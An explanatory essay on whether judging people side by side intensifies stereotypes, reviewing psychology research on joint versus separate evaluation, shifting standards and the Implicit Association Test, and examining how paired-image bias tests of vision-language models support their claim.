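# Do stereotypes intensify when people are compared? Evidence from psychology and from paired-image tests of AI

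## What does it mean to say that comparison intensifies a stereotype?

A stereotype is a belief that links a trait or role to a social group, for example, that the Dutch are tall or that engineers are men. Psychologists have studied stereotypes for decades, and computer scientists now look for their counterpart in AI models, where "stereotype" means a learned association rather than a belief. Researchers in both fields can ask a person or a model to judge people one at a time or two together. The amount of stereotyping sometimes differs between the two arrangements, and some AI researchers have come to believe that comparison increases it.

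*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) describes three traditions of thinking about stereotypes. Economists have treated a stereotype as a rational guess about an individual based on the make-up of the group. A sociological tradition treats it as a false and derogatory generalisation that grows out of prejudice. Social psychologists, whose approach the paper follows, treat it as a mental shortcut that starts from a real difference between groups, a "kernel of truth", and may exaggerate it. For example, people picture Floridians as elderly because old people are more common in Florida than in the rest of the United States, yet only about 17% of Floridians are 65 or over. On this account, people form a stereotype partly by comparing groups. Whether they rely on it more when they judge two individuals side by side is a separate question.

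### One cook or two

A judge could evaluate photographs of a man and a woman cooking in similar kitchens either separately or jointly. In separate evaluation, the judge sees only one photograph and rates that person's suitability for a job as a cook, perhaps from 1 to 10. In joint evaluation, the judge sees both photographs before answering. The terms come from research on how people value goods, settlements and job candidates, which Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) reviewed in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*. They treat the distinction as a continuum. Someone who rates the woman a minute after rating the man may still have him in mind, so a purely separate evaluation needs a judge who never sees the other photograph. Testing people this way requires two groups of participants, while testing an AI model usually requires only a new conversation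 for each photograph.

The comparison effect is the difference in stereotyping between joint and separate evaluation of the same people on the same question. Suppose judges give a man an average rating of 7.0 and a woman 6.8 when they see each separately, and 7.3 and 6.5 when they see the two together. The gap grows from 0.2 to 0.8, so the comparison effect is 0.6 points. If the gap had narrowed, the effect would be negative, meaning that comparison weakened the stereotype.

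In a careful test, researchers also specify beforehand which choice would count as stereotypical. Many people associate cooking at home with women and the chef's job with men, so a preference for either candidate could otherwise be called stereotypical after the fact.

Many joint tests use a forced choice instead of ratings, so the judge must name one of the people shown. *VIGNETTE*, a large test of AI models (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025), uses the question "Who should I hire as a cook?" for the cooking case. The usual measure is selection frequency, the share of times a group is chosen when it is an option. If every pair has one man and one woman, an even-handed judge would pick each about half the time.

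The AI systems tested are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Researchers can show such a model two people in a composite image, which is a single file with the two side by side, or in a multi-image prompt, which contains two or more separate files. Raj and colleagues chose composites because, they argue, models attend unevenly to several images and have trouble combining them.

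Forced answers and joint evaluation often occur together, but they don't have to. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) uses separate evaluation with a forced answer. The model sees one image and must pick one job title from a list of 32, however little the image reveals. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) also forces an answer, but uses joint evaluation. The model sees two edited versions of one photograph and must answer A or B to questions such as which person looks more educated. If the second kind of test found more stereotyping than the first, the presence of another person would be only one of several possible reasons.

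### Three claims in one sentence

"Comparison intensifies stereotypes" can mean at least three things, which are easiest to tell apart using a latent score. A latent score is the unobserved value that a judge gives a person on a trait before turning it into a rating or a choice.

On the *creation* reading, seeing the two cooks together changes the latent scores. The man and the woman each score 7 when judged alone. When they are shown side by side, gender is the most obvious difference between two otherwise similar pictures, so the judge relies on it and the woman's score drops to 6. This reading also covers a milder case, where comparison widens a small existing gap.

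On the *revelation* reading, the judge's scores were 7 and 6 all along, and the separate ratings concealed the difference. A person who wants to appear fair might give both cooks a 7. A model trained against biased remarks might answer "yes" to "Would you hire this person?" for each of them. The difference appears only when the judge has to rank the two, and the judge's opinion of each cook stays the same.

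In the *inflation* reading, comparison also leaves the latent scores unchanged, but the difference between them is tiny, say 7.01 against 7.00. A judge who always names the higher scorer will then pick the man every time, and the selection frequency of 100% will look like severe bias.

Each possibility leads to quite different practical advice. If comparison creates the bias, an employer can avoid it by considering applicants one at a time. If comparison reveals the bias, the same policy only hides it, and it can still affect any decision fine-grained enough to register it. If comparison inflates the bias, the employer has less to worry about either way, unless the job goes to whoever is rated slightly higher. In that case, even a trivial preference matters when it is repeated over thousands of hires. All three could happen at once.

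A recent paper on text-only language models shows how easily the readings can be confused. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) contrast questions about one person ("Should the school hire Mary?") with a choice between two, Mary or James. They describe comparative settings as "aggressive catalysts for latent discrimination". "Latent" suggests that the bias was already there, which is revelation, while "catalysts" suggests that comparison starts something, which is closer to creation. Inflation also remains possible, because the answer changes from yes or no to a choice of names. They acknowledge that they observed only the models' behaviour and did not isolate the mechanism behind the shift.

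In psychology, Hsee and colleagues distinguish the *evaluation mode*, which is joint or separate, from the *evaluation scale*, the kind of answer participants have to give. An experiment in their review, by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), shows why the distinction matters. Participants imagined a money dispute with a neighbour and considered two possible settlements. One gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each side $500. When participants saw both settlements together, 75% judged the unequal but richer one more acceptable. When they saw the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. However, participants in the joint condition made a choice and those in the separate condition filled in a rating scale, so the mode and the scale changed together.

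In his own 1996 study, Hsee used the same response scale for all participants. They imagined that they owned a consulting firm and needed a programmer in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and averaged 4.9. Some participants saw both candidates and others saw only one, but all were asked how much salary they would pay.

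| | 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | 10 programs, grade average 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates seen separately | $26,800 | $32,700 |
| Candidates seen together | $33,200 | $31,200 |

The preference reversed even though the question stayed the same, so a switch from ratings to choices cannot explain the reversal. Comparison affected the experienced candidate's salary most, raising it by $6,400 while lowering the other's by $1,500. Hsee and colleagues attribute this to what they call evaluability. Few people know whether 70 programs is a lot until they see another candidate with 10, but they can judge a grade average on its own. Comparison therefore gives more weight to attributes that are hard to judge in isolation.

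This is good evidence that comparison can change a valuation and not just how people report it. It is not evidence about stereotypes, since nothing in the study depended on the candidates' social groups. We also can't predict from it whether comparing the cooks would make gender matter more or less. Gender is usually visible in a single photograph, and most judges already have associations with it, so a second photograph may add little to its influence. Skill at cooking is harder to judge from one picture. If seeing both photographs made a difference in skill easier to notice, judges might rely less on gender.

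Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, concludes that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable in itself, so the joint answer shouldn't be treated as the judge's real opinion and the separate one as a disguise. He argues that joint evaluation offers more information but isn't more reliable as a result. It can bring out a characteristic that people overlook when they see one option alone, but the contrast between two options can also distort judgement and give a difference too much weight. Sunstein says the better choice depends on the purpose, such as preventing discrimination.

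### Where the claim appears in AI testing, and what stands behind it

*VIGNETTE* contains more than 30 million synthetic images, most of them pairs, and *DeepBias* (2026) lists it among the representative tests of bias in vision-language models. In the introduction to *VIGNETTE*, Raj and colleagues criticize earlier work for treating each image as an independent case and ignoring how stereotypes "may intensify through comparison". The wording is cautious, and it is unclear which of the three readings they mean. They cite only one paper for this claim, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets*.

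Visual question answering is the task of answering a question about a picture. Models learn it from large datasets of images, questions and answers, and they often pick up shortcuts from the wording. A model may answer "yellow" to any question about the colour of a banana, even when the banana in the picture is green. Hirota and colleagues reasoned that models could learn social stereotypes in the same way, so they checked five widely used datasets for stereotypes. People wrote the questions in four of the datasets, and software generated those in the fifth, GQA.

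The audit counts a question as being about women if it contains words such as "woman", "girl" or "she" and no male words, and as being about men if it contains male words and no female ones. Every dataset had many more questions about men than about women.

| Dataset | Questions about men | Questions about women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome | 111,286 | 56,013 | 2.0 |
| Visual7W | 10,641 | 5,030 | 2.1 |
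| VQA 2.0 | 64,990 | 31,690 | 2.1 |
| GQA (a sample of about a fifth) | 296,242 | 178,518 | 1.7 |
| OK-VQA | 868 | 443 | 2.0 |

The answers also differ between men and women. In VQA 2.0, "skateboarding" is the answer to 835 questions about men and 60 about women. This gap is fourteenfold, partly because there are more questions about men; per question, it is about sevenfold. Hirota and colleagues correct for the difference in question numbers with a bias score. If an answer occurs *m* times for men and *w* times for women, and there are *r* times as many questions about men, the score is *m* / (*m* + *r* × *w*). A score of 0.5 means no skew, and a score near 1 means the answer occurs almost only for men. Skateboarding scores about 0.87. Food-related words such as "cake" and "knife" lean towards women in VQA 2.0. In OK-VQA, where each question has a topic label, questions about cooking also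 lean towards women, while those about science, vehicles and sports lean towards men.

They also read more than 300 samples from each dataset. Stereotyped answers tended to appear when the question could not be answered from the image. For example, annotators who were asked what two women in a photograph were talking about answered "men", "hair" and "shopping". Such samples were common in VQA 2.0 and OK-VQA, where one person writes the question and others answer it, and they also appeared in Visual Genome. They found none in GQA or in Visual7W, which filters out questions that can't be answered from the image. In a parallel analysis of race, they found that the answers "White" or "Caucasian" appear about 3.45 times as often as "Black" or "African" in VQA 2.0.

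All of this concerns what the datasets contain. The only comparison Hirota and colleagues make is between the statistics for one group and those for another. They do not test a model, or check whether someone's judgement of a person seen alone changes when a second person comes into view. Their gender analysis also leaves out the questions closest to a direct comparison, those that mention both a man and a woman, because such questions fit neither category. The appendix adds only the word lists, the cut-offs for the bias score, the charts for the other four datasets and more sample questions.

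The citation therefore does not support the claim. A mix-up with another paper by the same team is unlikely, because the reference list in *VIGNETTE* has only this one. Its appendix cites the audit twice more in a single paragraph, with descriptions that are hard to reconcile. The first groups the audit with early work on classification and attribute recognition, and the second with studies that use "pairwise setups to examine gendered decision-making". The second description is wrong, though it would fit the other work cited there, Wan and Chang's 2024 test of image generators, which puts two people in one picture.

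According to the audit, datasets used to train these models link women with cooking and men with sport, and human annotators fall back on stereotypes when a picture leaves a question open. A photograph of two equally capable cooks doesn't show which one to hire, so a stereotyped answer would not be surprising. But a photograph of one cook doesn't show whether that cook is suitable either, and the audit gives no reason to expect more stereotyping with two people in view than with one. Evidence for that has to come from experiments that ask the same question about the same people, with some judges seeing them alone and others seeing them together.

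## Do direct comparisons reveal stereotypes that separate ratings hide?

People can give a man and a woman the same rating for a trait and still believe that the man has more of it. In 1991, the psychologists Monica Biernat, Melvin Manis and Thomas Nelson published an explanation called the shifting standards model. Under this model, the revelation reading could be true because the judge holds the stereotype throughout but shows it only when they have to choose between the two people.

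### Tall for a woman

Words such as "tall" and "competent" depend on a point of comparison that speakers usually leave unstated. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Biernat uses the Obamas as an example. Barack Obama, at 6'1", is taller than Michelle Obama, at 5'11", but she is very tall for a woman, while he is just tall for a man.

In the model's first step, the judge forms an impression of the person, and the stereotype pulls this impression towards what the judge expects of the group. O'Shea and Wiers (2020) write in *Moving Beyond the Relative Assessment of Implicit Biases* that Biernat and Manis describe this step as automatic. In the second step, the judge turns the impression into an answer. If the question offers a scale from "short" to "tall", the judge compares a woman with other women and a man with other men. If the question asks for feet and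 inches, the judge can't do this, because an inch is the same length for everyone.

The Obamas don't illustrate bias, because he is taller. A better example of the stereotype's effect would be a woman and a man who are both exactly 5'9", judged by someone who expects women to be about 5'4" and men about 5'9".

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Actual height | 5'9" | 5'9" |
| Judge's estimate | 5'8" | 5'10" |
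| Height the judge expects of the group | 5'4" | 5'9" |
| Estimate minus expectation | +4 inches | +1 inch |
| Likely description | "very tall" | "fairly tall" |

When asked which of the two is taller, the judge will name the man. But with the same two height estimates in mind, the judge may well rate the woman higher on a scale from "short" to "tall".

Let *x* be the judge's estimate of a person's height and *m* the height the judge expects of that person's group. The judge's answer in inches depends on *x*, but the choice of adjective depends on *x* − *m*. The two people get equal adjectives whenever the difference between their estimated heights equals the difference between the heights expected of their groups. If the judge had estimated the woman at 5'5" and the man at 5'10", each would have been an inch above expectation and both would have seemed "fairly tall", so the judge could have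 rated them equally despite underestimating the woman by four inches.

Someone who calls a woman "very tall" is honestly answering a slightly different question from the one the researcher had in mind, whereas someone who rates two cooks equally to appear fair is suppressing a difference they know about. A promise of anonymity might change the ratings of the cooks, but it would have no obvious effect on the rating of the woman's height.

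### From photographs to softball

Biernat, Manis and Nelson first studied attributes that are measured in standard units. Participants looked at photographs of men and women and judged their heights, either in feet and inches or on a subjective scale. Biernat reports in the SPSP article that they rated women and men as equally "tall" but estimated the men to be taller in feet and inches. Participants even rated some women as more "financially successful" than men while believing that these women earned less a year. The height result also holds for older adults, who tend to rely on stereotypes more than young adults do.

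The same thing can happen with race and academic ability. O'Shea and Wiers describe research in which people predicted how Black and White applicants would do on an academic test. People gave both groups similar ratings on a scale from "very poorly" to "very well", but predicted higher numerical scores for White applicants.

In 1997, Biernat and Diane Kobrynowicz applied the model to job applicants. Participants rated a woman applying to be chief of staff as more "competent" than a man with an identical application, but rated her skill lower on a more objective measure. Biernat and Kobrynowicz also distinguished a minimum standard, the evidence a judge needs before thinking that someone might be able to do the job, from an ability standard, the evidence needed to be sure of it. In work that people associate with men, women face lower minimum standards but higher ability standards, according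 to Biernat Lab's *Stereotyping and Social Judgment*.

For example, a manager might take a woman seriously after two successful projects and a man only after three, but feel sure of the man's ability after five and of the woman's only after seven. Low expectations of women can cause both differences. They make a modest record look impressive for a woman, but they also make the manager slower to conclude that her success reflects ability rather than luck. The woman could then do better than the man when the manager shortlists candidates and worse when the manager makes a final decision.

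Biernat and Theresa Vescio's 2002 study of a mixed softball team is closer to a direct comparison. Participants acting as team managers cheered women more than men for hitting a single, but were more likely to bench women or give them the least important positions. A manager can cheer every player, so praise for a woman can reflect what the manager expects of women. But places on the team are limited, so the manager has to judge men and women against each other.

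The softball result is good evidence that praise and selection can favour different groups, but weaker evidence of prejudice. Men hit a softball harder on average, and a manager who knows little about the individual players could be relying on that difference. The decision is still stereotyped, because it treats each player as typical of a group. The same behaviour would be harder to defend in a job where the groups perform equally well.

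Biernat's SPSP article gives two more examples of the pattern, which Vescio calls "praise but no raise". In one study, women received more praise than comparable men for their work on an academic task but were less likely to become team captain. At a Wall Street law firm, supervisors wrote more favourable comments about female junior lawyers than about male ones, but gave the women lower scores on the numerical ratings that mattered for promotion.

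*Contextualizing gender disparities in online teaching evaluations for professors* (2023) applies the same reasoning to students' written reviews. A student who praises one professor can still praise all the others, so the student doesn't have to hold men and women to the same standard. The study therefore predicts that students will use different standards for male and female professors.

Findings on competence are less consistent than those on height. *Ability or luck*, a 2023 systematic review of how people explain others' success, discusses both the higher ability standard for women and studies that found no gender difference in how readily people credit success to ability. Some researchers take these null results as a sign that people now see skilled professional women as normal. Others suspect that the people being judged were so obviously able that a higher standard for women would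 not have shown up.

These studies asked about the causes of success and did not repeat Biernat and Kobrynowicz's procedure, so they aren't failed replications. But they point to a difficulty in testing the model, which predicts a shift only when the judge holds the stereotype. If a study finds no shift, the model may be wrong, or the participants may have expected the same of men and women. Researchers need to measure those expectations separately to tell which explanation is right.

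### A common scale or a second person?

Biernat treats objective judgements and direct comparisons as two ways to reveal the same stereotype. In an example from Biernat Lab, people rate a woman as more aggressive than a comparable man. But if they have to choose the more aggressive of the two, or rate their aggression "objectively", they tend to see the man as more aggressive.

However, a forced choice requires two people, while an estimate in inches requires only one. Supervisors at the law firm assessed each lawyer individually, and the gap between men and women appeared when they switched from words to numbers. A single standard for everyone seems to be enough to expose the stereotype, and a comparison is one way of imposing that standard.

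Most of these experiments therefore vary what Hsee and colleagues call the evaluation scale, not the evaluation mode. Participants who estimate heights in inches see the same men and women as those who use adjectives, so the difference between their answers is not a comparison effect. But the experiments can explain why a researcher who switches from adjective ratings of one person to a forced choice between two may find a stereotype, even if seeing the second person didn't change the judge's opinion of the first.

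A fuller experiment would cross the two factors:

| | Adjective scale | Common unit or forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| One person in view | Ratings may look equal | Stereotype appears |
| Two people in view | Depends on whether the judge keeps separate standards | Stereotype appears |

The lower left cell is the most informative. Suppose judges see a man and a woman together and rate each on a scale from "incompetent" to "competent". If they still compare her with women and him with men, the ratings should be close to equal. If seeing the pair leads them to judge both by one standard, the ratings should differ more, even on the same scale. That would be a true comparison effect, but it would still be revelation, because the standard would have changed while the latent scores stayed the same.

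A scale can leave room for shifting standards even when it uses numbers. A 10 out of 10 for suitability as a cook has no fixed meaning, and a judge could easily give one to someone who is excellent "for a man" in a home kitchen. Dollars are harder to reinterpret. Hsee's experiment with the two programmers asked everyone for a salary, so standards would have had little room to shift even if one candidate had been a woman. The numerical ratings at the law firm fall in between. They had no natural unit, but they affected promotion, which may have given supervisors a reason to hold everyone to the same standard.

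### Implicit bias and relative behaviour

Researchers have also studied whether comparative measures of behaviour are more closely related to people's attitudes. They use the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998 to measure how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories. In one part of the race version, participants press one key for White people and for good things, and another key for Black people and for bad things. In the other part, White people share a key with bad things and Black people share one with good things. If participants are faster with the first arrangement, researchers infer that they associate White people with good things, Black people with bad things, or both. The score is based on the difference in average reaction time between the two parts.

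Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, combined 217 research reports covering 36,071 participants to test whether people with higher scores also treat the groups more unequally. The behaviour ranged from how far people sat from a Black person to how Swedish personnel managers treated obese job applicants. For each study, they recorded the correlation between implicit bias and behaviour, with a positive number meaning that more bias went with more discrimination. The average correlation was .10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

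Kurdi and colleagues call a measure of behaviour relative if it involves both groups and absolute if it involves only one. For example, the amount someone donates to a Black student group is an absolute measure, while the difference between that amount and a donation to a White student group is a relative one. Relative measures include ratings that compare the groups directly and scores that researchers calculate by subtracting one response from another.

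| Measure of behaviour | Average correlation with implicit bias | 95% confidence interval | Independent effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative rating | .151 | .057 to .242 | 24 |
| Difference between two responses | .133 | .076 to .190 | 58 |
| Single rating, stigmatized group | .085 | .069 to .101 | 202 |
| Single rating, non-stigmatized group | .051 | .022 to .081 | 93 |

Relative measures correlate more strongly with behaviour, but none of the correlations is large. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that goes with variation in the score, which is about 2.3% for relative ratings and 0.7% for single ratings of the stigmatized group. Kurdi and colleagues warn against inferring a difference between categories from these averages alone, but they report a significant effect of the scoring method from separate models that compare the categories directly.

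Two features of relative measures could explain the advantage. First, the IAT is relative, so it should match behaviour better when the behaviour measure also contrasts two groups. Second, a difference score removes habits unrelated to bias. Suppose Ann gives $40 to a White student group and $30 to a Black one, while Ben gives $5 to each. A researcher who looked only at the donations to the Black group would think Ben was more biased. Taking the difference between each person's two donations removes the effect of generosity and shows that only Ann treated the groups unequally.

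The meta-analysis also reports a much higher average correlation, .37, for 24 effect sizes from 13 studies that met five conditions. They used a relative measure of behaviour, focused on the link between implicit bias and behaviour, used the standard IAT or one particular variant, contrasted polar-opposite attributes, and chose a behaviour that corresponded closely to the attitude. The .37 is therefore not the correlation for relative behaviour in general. When Kurdi and colleagues dropped the conditions on relative measurement and polar opposites, the average fell to .23, but because they dropped both together, this step doesn't show how much of the fall was due to relative measurement. The average fell to .13 after they also dropped the conditions on correspondence and the type of test.

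The correspondence condition is also less well supported than the others. The regular coders' ratings of correspondence predicted stronger correlations, but the ratings of a coder who had not seen the results did not. Kurdi and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the results may have influenced the regular coders.

### Are relative judgements more diagnostic of bias?

Some researchers who test language models have since used the meta-analysis to argue that relative judgements are more diagnostic of bias than absolute ones. The meta-analysis supports this only in the sense that relative behaviour correlates somewhat better with IAT scores. It is not evidence that people discriminate more when they compare, or that the gap between groups is larger in a forced choice.

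A correlation describes differences between participants. Suppose everyone in a study donates exactly $10 more to the White group than to the Black group. The bias would be large and universal, but it couldn't correlate with anything because it would be the same for every participant. Conversely, the average gap could be zero and the correlation high if some participants favoured one group and others favoured the other.

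The figures also give little reason to think direct comparison has a special role. Relative ratings had an average correlation of .151 and difference scores .133, and their confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. If a researcher can get nearly the same result by collecting a response to each group and subtracting, then most of the benefit comes from having data on both groups, which separate evaluations of the same candidates could also provide. The overlap doesn't prove that the two methods are equivalent, since only 24 independent effect sizes came from relative ratings, and these varied more than those in the other categories.

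A higher correlation with the IAT is also useful only if the IAT is a good indicator of bias, and psychologists disagree about that. Fuller (2021), in *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?*, traces the dispute through several meta-analyses. In 2009, Greenwald and colleagues estimated an average correlation of .24 between the IAT and racial behaviour. In 2013, Oswald and colleagues put it at .14 for race and ethnicity and concluded that the test predicted discrimination no better than asking people about their attitudes. Carlsson and Agerström reanalysed the same studies in 2016, counted only discriminatory behaviour, and found .15. A 2019 meta-analysis by Forscher and colleagues, which covered implicit measures more broadly, found .09.

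Part of the disagreement is about which behaviour to include. Greenwald and colleagues left out behaviour that a study's authors had not expected to be related to the test, arguing that it would dilute the average. Oswald and colleagues included it, because researchers with different theories make different predictions and excluding some behaviour can lose information. Fuller considers both choices justifiable.

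They also disagree about how much a small correlation matters. Fuller points out that taking ibuprofen correlates with headache relief at about .14, and few people would call that trivial. Tests of general mental ability, by contrast, correlate with job performance at .28 to .38. Fuller concludes that implicit racial biases plausibly have significant discriminatory effects, but accepts that the correlations alone don't show that the biases cause the behaviour.

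Kurdi and colleagues make a similar case with the 5.7 million job openings in the United States in March 2017. They calculate that if an equally qualified man and woman applied for each one, a correlation of .10 between implicit gender bias and hiring would give 3.36 million jobs to men and 2.34 million to women. Small preferences do add up over many hires, but the calculation treats a correlation as an average gap. A correlation of .10 indicates how much more often managers with high bias scores choose men than managers with low scores do. The total number of men hired also depends on how often the low scorers choose men, which the correlation doesn't measure.

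The quality of the underlying studies limits what either side can claim. The median sample had only 40 people, too few to detect correlations of this size reliably, and Kurdi and colleagues say that researchers should never have run many of these studies. Unlike Oswald and colleagues, they found that implicit measures did predict behaviour beyond people's self-reported attitudes. But that analysis needed the reliability of each measure, and only 20% of studies reported it for the implicit measure, so the team had to fill in most of the values statistically.

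### What a difference leaves out

O'Shea and Wiers accept that relative questions often predict better, and they give an example of their own from 2018 data on White visitors to Project Implicit, a website where people can take the IAT. The visitors had answered six questions about whether it is acceptable to discriminate against people on the basis of stereotypes about their race. A single question about preferring White or Black people correlated at .33 with these answers. Warmth towards Black people correlated at −.22, and warmth towards White people at just .03.

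Even so, answers to the separate questions indicated that support for discrimination went with colder feelings towards Black people and had almost nothing to do with feelings towards White people. The relative question couldn't show this because it combines the two feelings. Someone who is very positive about White people and neutral about Black people would get much the same relative score as someone who is neutral about White people and very negative about Black people. O'Shea and Wiers consider these different forms of bias. The distinction matters in practice because a training course that lowers people's relative scores may have made them less hostile to one group or just less enthusiastic about the other.

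A relative score can leave out how warmly people feel towards each group. White visitors' warmth ratings averaged 7.28 towards White people and 7.06 towards Black people, both well above neutral. A relative score would record only a small preference for White people, which a reader could easily mistake for dislike of Black people. Still, people may have been reluctant to admit negative feelings. O'Shea and Wiers suspect that this reluctance affects separate questions more than relative ones, because someone who states a preference can explain it as loyalty to their own group. If so, a comparison might reveal a bias partly because it lets people express that bias in an acceptable way.

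Relative questions also give everyone the same reference point, which helps because people use rating scales differently. A person who rates both groups at 5 and a person who rates both at 10 are equally even-handed, but they look very different if a researcher uses only one of the ratings. O'Shea and Wiers warn that respondents will probably compare the groups anyway if the two separate questions appear next to each other on a questionnaire.

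On the IAT, the advantage of relative scores may come partly from using more data. A 2005 study by Brian Nosek and colleagues found that relative scores matched people's stated attitudes better than separate scores for each group did. But a relative score uses twice as many responses. O'Shea and Wiers point out that the difference disappeared when Nosek's team calculated both kinds of score from the same number of responses.

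In at least one experiment, separate estimates of people's attitudes predicted their behavior better than a relative score did. Meissner and Rothermund (2013) gave people an Implicit Association Test that contrasted fruit with chocolate, then offered them one or the other to eat during a short film. The relative score did not predict how much of either food they ate. When a statistical model estimated attitudes to each food separately, its estimate for chocolate predicted how much chocolate people ate. Someone who loves both foods and someone who is indifferent to both could get the same relative score, although the first would probably eat far more.

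A relative score also depends on what the researcher chooses as the other half of the pair. O'Shea and Wiers describe an experiment by Robinson and colleagues (2005) in which one version of the IAT contrasted smoking with not smoking and another with stealing. Smoking came out unfavourably in the first version and favourably in the second. People's attitude to smoking may have been the same in both, since stealing is a worse alternative than not smoking. Or the contrast may have changed how they saw smoking. A relative score can't show which of these happened.

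## Does a stereotype change with the group it is compared to?

Under the shifting standards model, a judge's stereotype stays the same and only the way of expressing it changes. Other psychologists and economists argue that the stereotype itself depends on the comparison. In an example from Bordalo and colleagues, someone who compares the Irish with Europeans in general will think of red hair, but someone who compares them with the Scots is more likely to think of Catholicism, because the two nations differ most in religion. If stereotypes work like this, seeing two people together could change what a judge believes about each of them, as the creation reading requires.

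### Lines, months and silhouettes

The idea goes back to an experiment by Tajfel and Wilkes (1963), who asked people to estimate the lengths of eight lines, each about 5% longer than the one before. For some participants, the four shorter lines were always labeled A and the four longer ones B. Others saw the lines without letters, or with letters assigned at random. Participants who saw the systematic labels judged the two sets of lines to be further apart in length, an effect psychologists call accentuation. Random letters had no such effect.

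Krueger and Clement (1994), in *Memory-Based Judgments About Multiple Categories*, give the averages from a reanalysis of the data:

| | Four shorter lines | Four longer lines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual length | 17.48 cm | 21.23 cm | 3.75 cm |
| Estimates with random letters or none | 17.76 cm | 22.20 cm | 4.44 cm |
| Estimates with systematic letters | 17.29 cm | 22.63 cm | 5.34 cm |

People exaggerated the gap even without useful letters, and the letters added another 0.9 cm, or about a fifth. Tajfel and Wilkes thought this was relevant to stereotypes. If the letters A and B can make lines seem more different, the labels "man" and "woman" might make people seem more different too.

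Accentuation theory also predicts that members of the same class should look more alike, an effect called assimilation. Tajfel and Wilkes reported some evidence of this, but Krueger and Clement note that estimated differences within each class were no smaller with the systematic letters than without them. *Category Boundaries and Category Labels* (Foroni and Rothbart, 2011) likewise concludes that the data support, at best, one form of exaggeration between classes.

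Other researchers had trouble reproducing even that result. *On the Role of Familiarity with Units of Measurement in Categorical Accentuation* (Corneille, Klein and colleagues, 2002) reports another attempt, in which Belgian and American participants gave estimates in either inches or centimetres. Labels had a stronger effect on people using the unfamiliar unit. Foroni and Rothbart describe the effect as appearing only in unfamiliar units. Either way, people seem to rely more on a label when they are unsure of the answer. A stranger's competence is much harder to estimate than the length of a line, so this result gives some reason to expect accentuation in judgements of people.

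Krueger and Clement studied the question with temperatures instead of lines, asking 177 students at Brown University to estimate the average temperature in Providence, Rhode Island, on 48 days of the year, four in each month. The students overestimated the difference between days in neighbouring months and underestimated the difference between days in the same month. Both errors fit accentuation theory, but after a second experiment Krueger and Clement attributed the whole effect to assimilation. If students shift their estimate for a late August day towards the August average and their estimate for an early September day towards the September average, the two estimates end up further apart without any contrast between the months.

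In Foroni and Rothbart's own experiments, participants looked at nine silhouettes of women, ordered from very thin to very heavy. They judged how similar pairs of silhouettes were and estimated each woman's weight in pounds. The researchers then added category boundaries, labels or both, and participants repeated the task. With labels, silhouettes in the same category seemed more alike and silhouettes in different categories seemed less alike. Labels that participants considered stronger had stronger effects. Even labels that participants had made up themselves affected their judgement, so the effect can't depend entirely on treating a label as a hint from someone better informed.

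A label can therefore distort judgement, but participants in these studies always had the whole series to judge. Corneille and Judd (1999) came closer to testing comparison. In three studies, participants formed an impression of one category, either alone or in the context of another, and then judged how typical various examples were of the first. Participants who had seen the second category exaggerated the differences between the two on the dimensions that separated them. They were also less sensitive to differences between individual examples on irrelevant dimensions. This resembles the contrast between separate and joint evaluation, except that participants compared categories, not individuals.

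### Americans and Scots

Alexander Haslam, John Turner and colleagues tested the idea on national stereotypes in a 1992 paper. They asked Australian students to describe Americans during the Gulf War of 1991 and varied which other countries the students had to consider. The students' descriptions of Americans changed with the comparison countries and over the course of the war. Haslam and Turner argue that this happens because people describe a group by whatever best distinguishes it from the others they have in mind.

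More specifically, this explanation predicts that a new comparison group will change a stereotype only on the traits where the two groups differ. For example, if people think the Scots are warmer than a neighbouring nation but equally hard-working, comparing the two should make the Scots seem warmer but no more hard-working. *On the context dependence of national stereotypes* (1997) tested this prediction on the stereotype of the Scottish and confirmed it. An improvement on every trait would have been less informative, because the comparison could have produced it simply by putting people in a better mood.

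In *Social categorization and group homogeneity*, Haslam, Oakes and colleagues asked participants how widely various traits applied within a group. The answers changed with the comparative context, and a second experiment with 297 participants found the same. But the answers also depended on how flattering the traits were, and participants applied traits that did not fit the stereotype to fewer members of their own group than of the other. People may therefore emphasize some differences out of pride in their group, not just because the differences are informative.

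Most of this evidence is from the 1990s, before psychologists routinely registered their predictions in advance. The 1992 study would also be hard to repeat exactly, because the war was changing people's opinions of Americans at the same time. The Scottish study is a useful check, as it tested the same explanation with another nation and without a war.

### Comparing men and women

Serge Guimond and colleagues applied the same reasoning to gender in *Social Comparison, Self-Stereotyping, and Gender Differences in Self-Construals* (2006). They had men and women compare themselves with either their own sex or the other sex, then describe themselves. Women described themselves as more oriented towards relationships and men as more independent when they had compared themselves with the other sex, but these usual differences shrank or disappeared when they had compared themselves with their own.

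This result could mean that comparison with men changes how a woman sees herself, or only that it changes the standard she uses to rate herself. In the second case, she could rate herself as more caring next to men than next to other women without changing her opinion of herself. Asking how many hours a week people spend helping friends would make the answers less sensitive to shifting standards.

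Bordalo and colleagues cite related experiments in which researchers drew attention to one part of a person's identity. Margaret Shih and colleagues found in 1999 that Asian American women performed better on a mathematics test after being reminded of their ethnicity than after being reminded of their gender. This fits the idea that a woman may compare herself with other ethnic groups after the first reminder and with men after the second. However, Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers doubt that such reminders reliably have an effect.

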